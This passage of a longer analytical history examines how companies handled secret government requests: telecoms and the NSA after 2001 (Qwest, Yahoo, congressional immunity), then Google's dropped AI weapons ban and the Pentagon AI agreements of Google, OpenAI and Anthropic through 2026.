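Tordella's point about the companies' ignorance is stronger for the 1940s than for the 1960s. At first they had reason to think the Army wanted only foreign governments' telegrams. This part of the programme might have survived in court, since a federal appeals court held in 1974 that section 605 did not forbid surveillance solely for foreign intelligence. But the watch list also served domestic purposes, and the companies did not know about it partly because they never asked.

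The lawsuits Snider had predicted soon came. He worried at the time that the committee had ruined the agencies' relations with private companies, but he later saw that cooperation continued and became more formal. Lawyers were more involved, and the responsible officials signed written agreements. After the attacks of September 2001, the government again asked communications companies to help with secret surveillance.

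## Phone and internet companies after 11 September 2001

Between 2001 and 2003 the NSA asked at least seven American phone and internet companies for secret help in finding terrorists. Three took part for years, one helped a little, and three stayed out. The fullest comparison of their decisions is in a draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 and which identifies the companies only by the letters A to G. Two companies that refused are also known by name: Qwest, a phone company that declined to hand over its customers' call records, and Yahoo, which fought the government in a secret court.

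### What the NSA wanted

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect the content and metadata of phone calls and internet messages. Metadata is information about a call or message, such as the two phone numbers and the length of a call, or the sender and recipient of an email. The NSA could collect content if it had probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. The rule for metadata was looser, requiring that one party be abroad or that none be a known US citizen. Analysts wanted metadata in bulk so that they could trace the contacts of a suspect's number, and then the contacts of those contacts.

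Much of this would normally have needed an order from the special court set up under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which Congress passed after the revelations about SHAMROCK. The NSA thought the court was too slow, because an ordinary request took four to six weeks on average and an emergency one at least a day. Officials considered asking Congress to amend the law but dropped the idea. The inspector general could not establish why, though some people recalled a fear that public debate would expose the agency's methods.

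The administration relied instead on the president's constitutional powers as commander-in-chief. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions, according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, which the inspectors general of five agencies published in 2009. His first opinion on the programme is dated 2 November 2001, weeks after collection began. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see the original opinion, the vice-president's lawyer refused, but read him a few paragraphs over a classified phone line. The companies therefore had to trust legal reasoning that the NSA's lawyers had not read.

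### Seven companies, 147 letters

Companies A and B both contacted the NSA in the weeks after the attacks to ask how they could help. Company B had noticed odd calling patterns around 11 September and offered its records, but the agency did not yet have the authority to accept them and suggested that the company contact the FBI.

On 8 October the NSA told its staff to approach companies A, B and C, which together gave it access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out of the United States. The staff told the companies that taking part was voluntary. All three agreed within days, each officially unaware that the others had, and began collecting before the first formal letters went out on 16 October. The draft's dates are not quite consistent, since it also records phone calls supplied by A and B reaching the NSA on 6 October.

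The president renewed his authorisation about every 45 days, and the NSA sent new letters each time. It had sent 147 by December 2006.

| Company | Letters | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | Supplied calls, emails, call records and internet metadata |
| B | 44 | Supplied the same four kinds of data |
| C | 46 | Supplied calls throughout, some call records in 2002 and 2003, and emails and internet metadata from 2005 |
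| D | 11 | Supplied a small amount of email in 2003 |
| E | 2 | Its chief executive agreed in February 2002, but its general counsel finally declined |
| F | 0 | Its chief executive agreed, but the company stayed out over liability |
| G | 0 | Its general counsel wanted outside advice, and the NSA dropped the request |

The letters said that the president had authorised the work and that the attorney general considered it lawful. This gave the companies weak legal protection, because no court had approved the programme and the assurance came from the administration that wanted the data. In March 2004 the Justice Department concluded that FISA prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata. The attorney general did not approve that month's authorisation, so the next letters said that the president's counsel had approved it. The inspector general recorded no objection from any of the companies.

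Company C had asked for something stronger in June 2003, when its general counsel and chief of staff, citing corporate liability, requested a written opinion from the attorney general that the programme was legal and a directive to comply. On 8 August the attorney general sent a letter that called the request lawful and directed the company to comply. With a directive, a company that is sued can say that it obeyed an order and did not volunteer, but Company C had already been helping for 20 months when it asked for one.

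Lawyers were a stronger check at the companies that stayed out. The NSA asked Company E for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. Its chief executive agreed on 11 February 2002, and eight days later the company proposed ways to copy the records regularly. Talks continued into 2003, but the general counsel still had not agreed and eventually refused. The NSA wanted the content of emails from Company F. The company's legal staff brought in an independent lawyer who had once worked for the NSA, and asked for a letter from the attorney general. That December, the NSA heard that the chief executive had agreed, but the company never took part.

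Company G's general counsel only wanted a second opinion, but the NSA decided that the company's data was not worth the risk of telling another lawyer about the secret. The White House had to approve security clearances for the companies' outside lawyers, so asking for independent advice could be enough to end the NSA's interest. In 1945, by contrast, the telegraph executives overruled their lawyers once they expected official protection.

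### Qwest says no

The public first heard of a refusal in May 2006, when USA Today reported that Qwest had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records, while AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had handed over records of tens of millions of customers' calls. According to CBS News' *Why Qwest Hung Up On NSA*, the agency told Qwest that refusing could compromise national security and hurt its chances of winning classified contracts. People familiar with the talks said the agency also described Qwest as the only large phone company still refusing.

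Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the NSA had a warrant or any other legal authority. His lawyer said Nacchio learned that the agency had none and did not want to seek any, and that he concluded that handing over the records would break the privacy rules in the Telecommunications Act. People familiar with the talks said Qwest's lawyers suggested taking the request to the FISA court, but the NSA refused because the court might not agree. They said the agency also rejected the idea of a letter from the attorney general's office. Company C obtained such a letter. Nacchio resigned in June 2002, and his successor, Richard Notebaert, ended the talks in 2004.

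Nacchio later said in court papers, described in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), that the first request came earlier, at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks. He had gone there to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernise the NSA's computer systems. He said that he turned down a separate request, which the government blacked out of the published papers, and that the agency retaliated by denying Qwest the Groundbreaker contract and perhaps other work.

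There is good reason to be cautious about this story. In April 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio on 19 counts of insider trading over $52 million in stock sales. Prosecutors said he sold while hiding the risk that Qwest would miss its revenue targets, and he wanted to reply that he had expected lucrative secret contracts. In *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio*, the appeals judge McConnell (2008) held that this would not have cleared him even if true, because an executive who trades on secret good news as well as secret bad news has broken the law "in two respects, not none". McConnell's panel ordered a new trial for a different reason, but the full court reinstated the conviction five to four, according to ABA Journal's *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO*. Because the secret contracts were no defence to the charge, the courts did not need to decide whether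 the NSA had punished Qwest.

Prosecutors also pointed out that Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group that won Groundbreaker in July 2001, which makes a blacklist less likely. emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007), a post on a blog that followed the case closely, replied that prosecutors did not dispute in their filing that the NSA had asked for something Qwest thought illegal. The reply is fair, but it supports only the claim that Qwest refused. Companies lose government contracts for many reasons, and no public evidence shows that Qwest lost this one because it refused.

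### Who refused, and when

Officials who spoke to the New York Times in December 2007 supported Nacchio's date but described a different request. emptywheel's *Someone Doesn't Want the Telecoms to Get Immunity* quotes them as saying that Qwest refused in early 2001 to give the NSA access to its most localized switches, which mainly carry domestic calls. emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) reports that one official thought the executives had misunderstood, because the agency meant to single out only foreigners. Access to switches differs from a copy of the call records, so Qwest may have refused two separate requests, one before the attacks and one after.

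It is also unclear whether Qwest was the only company to refuse. In June 2006 USA Today said it could not confirm that BellSouth or Verizon had agreed to supply bulk records. ACLU's *Lawmakers Confirm NSA Spying Program* (2006) cites members of Congress who told the newspaper that AT&T had taken part and BellSouth had not. Some said that Verizon had also stayed out, though its subsidiary MCI had joined. If they were right, the NSA's description of Qwest as the only holdout may have been misleading. But BellSouth's staying out would not prove that it had refused a request. The NSA inspector general wrote that the agency had not sought help from local phone companies, because they would mainly have given it access to domestic calls.

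Many readers of the leaked draft have assumed that Company E is Qwest. The draft doesn't name the company, but the inference is plausible. Qwest was the main local phone company in Utah, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that Qwest had helped the FBI and the NSA monitor all emails and text messages around Salt Lake City during the Olympics. emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* identifies Company E as Qwest but lists several conflicts between the accounts. For example, the draft mentions only call records and dates the chief executive's agreement to three days after the Games began.

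If Company E was Qwest, Nacchio's reputation suffers, because he was still running Qwest in February 2002, when Company E's chief executive said yes. Hobson's *Former NSA executive* reports that Nacchio said he knew nothing about any help during the Olympics, and that officials could have dealt with other executives without telling him. Michael Hayden, the NSA's former director, denied in court papers that there was any blanket surveillance of the Games. The draft doesn't settle what happened in February 2001 either, because the inspector general's review covered only the period after the attacks. But according to both the newspaper and the draft, the company's lawyers resisted, and in the end it did not join the programme.

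### Yahoo goes to court

By January 2007 the FISA court had taken over what remained of the president's programme. The court was stricter than the president, and the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000. That August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let officials direct companies to help monitor people believed to be abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The Act also protected companies from lawsuits for obeying.

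Yahoo received its first directives that November and refused to comply. When the government asked the FISA court to compel it, Yahoo argued that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The case was secret, so Yahoo could not tell its users about it or seek public support.

On 25 April 2008 Judge Reggie Walton ordered Yahoo to comply. The company appealed and asked to hold off until the appeal was over, but the court refused. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo's outside lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, later calculated that the fine would have exceeded $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second. Yahoo began complying on 12 May. In August the appeals court accepted that the company could argue for its customers' rights, but ruled against it.

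The state overrode Yahoo's refusal about six months after the first directives. The public did not learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company in the case. It learned of the threatened fine only in September 2014, when Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, announced the release of about 1,500 pages of court papers.

### Immunity after the fact

While Yahoo was fighting in secret, phone companies faced about 40 lawsuits over the earlier programme, which the New York Times had partly exposed in December 2005. One privacy law that customers invoked sets minimum damages of $1,000 per person, so a company with millions of customers could in theory have owed billions. The Bush administration lobbied Congress for months to protect the companies. Officials expected Verizon and AT&T to benefit most, according to an Associated Press report in a press digest by EFF, a civil liberties group that was suing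 AT&T.

Congress protected the companies from lawsuits in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. A judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had not helped, or had helped under one of several kinds of legal authority. One of these was a written request indicating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The NSA's letters fitted this description well. The act did not specify who had to determine that the activity was lawful, so it could cover even the letters of March 2004. A federal judge dismissed the suits against the companies in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

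The companies' defenders argued that they had acted in an emergency on the government's written assurances, that they could not defend themselves without revealing secrets, and that ruining them would make other companies hesitate to help in the next emergency. Critics answered that large phone companies had expert lawyers who knew what FISA required, and that the lawsuits were one of the few ways to get a court to rule on the programme. The critics had the better argument about legality, though it seems unfair that the companies might have paid billions while the officials who had asked for their help paid nothing.

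Immunity also weakened the incentive to refuse. A general counsel who had warned in 2002 that helping could bankrupt the company turned out to be wrong about the cost, even if right about the law. A company that had stayed out gained nothing by its caution. In any later emergency, a chief executive could reasonably expect Congress to protect companies again, an assurance Forrestal could not give the telegraph companies in 1947. Lawyers still had a reason to insist on a written request, since a company that had helped after only a phone call might not qualify for immunity.

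The protection applied only to civil suits. For the president's programme, it covered only help given between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, so it would not have protected a company that agreed to the kind of request Nacchio described from February 2001. For future surveillance of foreigners abroad, the Act kept the system that Yahoo had challenged. Companies could contest a directive in the secret court, were immune from lawsuits if they obeyed, and risked punishment for contempt if they defied a court order.

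### Conscience or liability

Most of the recorded objections were about liability. Company C gave it as the reason for wanting a directive, and the NSA's general counsel gave it as the reason Company F stayed out. The inspector general recorded no reason for Company E's refusal, and Company G never reached the point of refusing. But these reasons all come from the NSA's side. An executive who thought the programme was wrong may have talked about lawsuits instead, because that was easier than telling an intelligence officer, a few months after the attacks, that the government was behaving badly.

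Qwest's reasons were mixed. Nacchio reportedly found the lack of a court order deeply troubling, and Qwest's lawyers worried about fines and about who else would see the data. The ethical and financial concerns are hard to separate because the privacy law penalised the same disclosure that would have wronged Qwest's customers.

A company's behaviour once the legal risk has gone is better evidence of its motives. Company C kept helping after it got its letter. After the newspaper exposure in December 2005, one participating company told the NSA that it would rather have a court order for its call records than keep supplying them voluntarily. The FISA court signed one in May 2006, and the company continued supplying the records without a break. The order benefited customers somewhat, because fewer people could see the data and the Justice Department supervised its use more closely. Qwest might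 well have complied with such an order too, since its own lawyers had suggested going to the court.

Yahoo refused even though the law already protected it from lawsuits if it complied, so fear of liability can't explain its decision. It spent money on a case it could not publicise, and risked enormous fines. It may also have had commercial reasons, because its many users abroad might leave if they learned of the surveillance. That same month, it was also under attack in Congress for giving Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist. Still, of all these companies, Yahoo has the strongest claim to have refused on principle.

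## Google's ban on AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Google employees pushed the company into giving up a Pentagon contract, and management then published a ban on AI for weapons. Google deleted the ban in February 2025, after six years and eight months. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### DeepMind's condition

In 2014, four years before the ban, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and promised that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military or weapons purposes, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner worked there as a research scientist, so he knows the laboratory well, but he is hardly neutral, because he resigned over the 2026 Pentagon deal.

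Once Google owned DeepMind, it could decide for itself whether to keep its promise. DeepMind's leaders later sought a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, which might have given them a way to enforce the promise, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. In 2018 DeepMind and all its co-founders signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without human control. The pledge covered only those who signed it and gave them no power over what Google sold.

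### Project Maven

Google's software for Project Maven identified and classified objects in drone footage (*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today, 2026). The Pentagon used the analysis in choosing targets, though the software did not fire weapons itself.

The April 2018 staff petition asking Pichai to cancel the contract drew about 4,000 signatures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Dozens of employees resigned, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but later reports mention only several.

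Google let the existing contract run but said it would not renew it. About a week later, on 7 June, it published its AI Principles. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, so the protesters changed what Google did but did not keep the technology from the military.

### What the principles ruled out

Google listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it
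- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- tools for surveillance that breaches "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The weapons clause was the firmest of the four, because it did not depend on weighing benefits or on what other countries considered normal. Employees had won it by objecting to Maven, but it is unclear whether it would have barred that project. Google could have said that the software's main purpose was to label objects in a video. A critic could have answered that labelling a truck directly facilitates injury when the label goes to someone deciding whether to bomb it.

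Google never promised to stay out of military work. In the document that set out its weapons ban, it said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said that when judging a possible use, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one.

Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, but it also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

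### The cloud contracts

The ban had some effect at first. Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, a decision Turner attributes to the principles. But Google was also building a cloud computing business, which rents out storage, processing power and software, and governments are among the largest customers. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

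The sharpest dispute was over Israel. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services there or denying them to particular government bodies. Google said the work was "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military tasks related to weapons or intelligence. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons makers.

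Google's distinction between weapons and general services is reasonable up to a point, since a company that stores a defence ministry's payroll is not an arms maker. But the phrase "not directed at" describes what Google intends the product to do, and the customer decides how to use it. SpaceX's terms for Starlink had the same gap. The distinction is harder to maintain for AI than for ordinary software, because a general image-recognition tool may need little change before an army can use it to find people. When Google agreed that it could not deny service to any Israeli government body, it gave up the most obvious way to enforce its ban against that customer.

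### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. It announced new principles in a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, was mainly about an annual report and did not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance". Bloomberg identified the deletion by comparing the principles page with earlier screenshots, according to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*.

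The new principles have three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. Under the second, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025) to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Part of the 2018 list survived. Google still commits itself to international law and human rights, and it still asks whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In 2018 that test applied alongside the ban on weapons. The revision removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance without replacing them, so the test now also has to cover weapons projects that the ban had ruled out.

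Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used. Governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, which companies could now follow. There was also a global competition for AI leadership as geopolitics grew more complex. They believed democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

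The ban counts as dropped because Google gave it up without any known order or threat from the government. DeepMind's older condition is harder to classify. If Google had abandoned it against Hassabis's wishes, it would count as a limit overridden by a new owner, but Hassabis helped write the announcement.

### Google's case for the change

Google has a serious argument against a list of forbidden applications. Such a list suits a company that builds a separate product for each use, as Google did for Maven, but it suits a general-purpose model much less well because the same model can draft a letter, translate an intercepted message or summarise a report on enemy positions. Rigid wording could have forced Google either to refuse harmless work or to stretch the promise on its website.

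Critics also tend to underrate the argument about democracies. If authoritarian governments build military AI anyway, a refusal by one of the best American developers doesn't prevent an arms race and may leave elected governments worse equipped. Hassabis told staff in January 2026 that he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach, according to a recording described by Claw Times. Tom Lue, the laboratory's vice-president of global affairs, said at the same meeting that it had a "robust process" for evaluating defence work.

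That process has led Google to turn down at least one weapons project. In February 2026, a year after deleting its ban on weapons, Google left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest following an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Tom's Hardware. SpaceX and xAI had reportedly entered the same contest.

These arguments support rewriting the ban more than deleting it. Google could have allowed defensive weapons, such as systems that shoot down missiles, while still ruling out weapons that operate without human control. Its decision to remove the surveillance clause is especially hard to explain, because a democracy can stay ahead of its rivals without violating accepted norms on surveillance. Turner similarly objects that a company can work with democratic governments and still restrict what they do with its products.

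He also disputes Hassabis's assurance to staff that "nothing's changed" about the principles. In his view, a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't later talk themselves out of it. Weighing benefits against risks each time gives no such protection, and the company can't do it without knowing how a customer will use the product.

### The Pentagon agreements

On 14 July 2025, five months after the revision, the Pentagon announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Google's award record lists prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" and an initial commitment of only $1,999,998, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that The Intercept obtained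 through a lawsuit, in which the companies agreed to build tools that would improve "military advantage" or help commanders make decisions.

In December 2025 Google became the first AI supplier on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, as Memorandum notes. Three million Pentagon personnel can use Google's Gemini models there, according to The Next Web.

The Pentagon then wanted Gemini for classified work. A memo of 9 January 2026 had given all its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms. Google signed on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended the 2025 contract and allowed Gemini to be used for "any lawful government purpose". On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks.

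The press has reported several of the terms, although the government had not released the full text of Google's classified agreement by September. Two uses receive special mention. The system is not meant to serve, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The sentence has three weaknesses:

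- "Should not" states a preference. Lawyers who spoke to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, said it places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.
- The words about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. On that reading, the agreement does not even discourage mass surveillance if a human supervises it properly.
- Surveillance of people outside the United States is not mentioned at all.

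Under other clauses, Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as 9to5Google reports, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI concluded that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. He and another expert thought the terms were weaker than those OpenAI had published.

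Google said it remained committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may well be sincere, but it will have trouble finding out whether the Pentagon follows this in practice. Turner suspects that the military runs Gemini on its own isolated computers, where Google could not see the requests. He is guessing, but it would be surprising if a classified network sent its users' questions back to Google.

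By December 2026, Google's remaining limits on military work were its commitment to international law and human rights, its terms of use, and an internal review that compares benefits with risks. The review can still stop a project like the drone swarm, where the product is clearly a weapon. It is much less useful for Gemini, because Google approved all lawful uses at once and the Pentagon does not need permission for each new one. The 2018 weapons clause would have been hard to reconcile with that agreement, since the law allows many uses of AI in weapons.

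### Protest without a veto

Before the deal, more than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work, arguing that this was the only way to ensure Google had no part in serious harm. Turner had instead collected about 250 signatures asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal. He thought management would accept losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few famous ones. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon. Turner doubts that Dean threatened to resign over Google's own agreement, so nobody knows whether such a threat would have worked.

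Management defended the work this time. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its earliest days, according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. He did not directly confirm that the contract existed.

Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the American and Israeli contracts. Dean had also left by August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

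In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven after the 2018 protests, and they feared it might pull out again. Google employees' support for Anthropic added to their doubts. The officials' wariness may have delayed the deal, but it could also have given Google a reason to offer looser terms to show that it was now a dependable supplier.

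### Why the ban lasted less than seven years

The ban was a company policy, so management could delete it without a vote, a notice period or anyone else's consent, including that of the employees who had won it. Protest worked in 2018 because managers feared what would happen if they ignored it, and once that fear faded, nothing else stopped them from removing the ban.

Staff had lost much of their bargaining power by 2026. Layoffs made resigning riskier, and managers hoped AI would replace some engineers anyway. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. The 2026 letter had gathered about a thousand signatures by early May, a quarter of the 2018 total. Some employees had not heard of the deal because Google never announced it internally.

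The product had changed too. Maven was a distinct project that engineers could refuse to work on. Gemini is Google's main AI model, and someone who improves its reasoning for schoolchildren also improves it for the Pentagon. An employee who objects to the military use cannot avoid contributing to it simply by transferring to another part of Gemini.

Competition and politics made it riskier for Google to refuse. By the time it signed, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic, which had refused, had been designated a supply-chain risk. Google had more to lose than a $200 million contract, because it sold cloud services across the government and was fighting antitrust cases. These pressures help to explain the terms of April 2026, but the threats against Anthropic came a year after Google deleted the ban in February 2025. Google had faced no public ultimatum then, and was responding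 to competition, a changed political climate and perhaps the prospect of defence contracts.

Some employees have since tried to make a limit harder to remove. Turner drafted a 25-page plan for a seven-seat review body under the chief scientist. Managers could have overruled the body, but they would have had to disclose doing so in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. They would also have had to give notice before abolishing the body. Hassabis referred the plan to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment.

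DeepMind's British employees have turned to trade unions. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted in a ballot backed a bid for recognition, Fortune (2026) reported. The employees want Google to restore the ban and to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the state conciliation service. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. In December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that about 1,200 employees would soon vote.

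The organisers also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Managers would find it harder to remove that right from a union contract than to delete a web page. But when a British union wins recognition through the legal procedure, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still refuse to discuss its military contracts.

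## OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed a ban on military use that had been broader than Google's. Anthropic has supplied the US military with its Claude models since 2024, but it kept its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its models for weapons development or for "military and warfare". On 10 January the company rewrote the policy and removed "military and warfare". The new version still prohibited using the models to harm other people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that the old wording left it unsure whether it could do useful national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

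OpenAI had a reasonable case for changing such a broad rule. Read literally, it would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to summarise patients' notes. But the company could have listed acceptable military uses, as Google did in 2018, and kept the ban on everything else. The rule it kept covers only harm and weapons, which arguably leaves out much of an army's wartime work, such as sorting intelligence reports and planning supply routes. There is no public evidence that any official had asked OpenAI to narrow its limit.

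In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms manufacturer, to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for combat and administrative work, and said that every use would have to comply with its usage policy. In February 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

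Meta and xAI resisted military use less. Meta's licence for its Llama models, which anyone can download, barred military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Researchers linked to the Chinese army had reportedly already adapted a Llama model, so the ban mainly restricted militaries that chose to comply with it. xAI had never made a point of refusing military work, and in February 2026 it agreed to allow "all lawful uses" of its models on classified networks.

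### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the government punished Anthropic for refusing one, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

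The contract terms it published were weaker than that list. They let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. On surveillance, they mostly required the Pentagon to obey existing law. Critics replied that existing law lets agencies buy Americans' location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant, and that an AI model could combine these into detailed profiles of millions of people.

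Within days, OpenAI amended the surveillance terms to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a further agreement. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the first version and that the deal had looked opportunistic.

OpenAI and its critics still disagree about whether the contract's terms bind the Pentagon. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. It also says that the models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it controls, and that it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. Critics answer that the word "intentionally" allows any surveillance that officials call incidental, and that outsiders can't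 check OpenAI's claims because it has not published the whole contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. He wrote it on the day his rival took over Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

The amended surveillance clause appears to forbid something the law allows, which makes it a real limit. The weapons clause adds little to the rules that already applied. OpenAI's control of its filters may matter more than either clause. Google, by contrast, has to adjust its filters when the government asks.

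### What Anthropic had accepted

Much of the evidence about Anthropic's dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the company's two lawsuits. The government did not dispute most of the facts she set out, but many rest on statements by Anthropic executives.

Anthropic had never refused military work in general. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's terms allowed these customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and Anthropic received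 one of the July 2025 agreements worth up to $200 million.

The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Better technology could remove that objection, so the weapons limit was closer to a safety warning than a permanent moral rule. His objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators never considered, so a practice could be legal and still violate Americans' rights.

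### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December to March, Amodei exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin found the exchanges respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

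Two episodes made officials wary. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael concluded that it wanted the power to approve military operations. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

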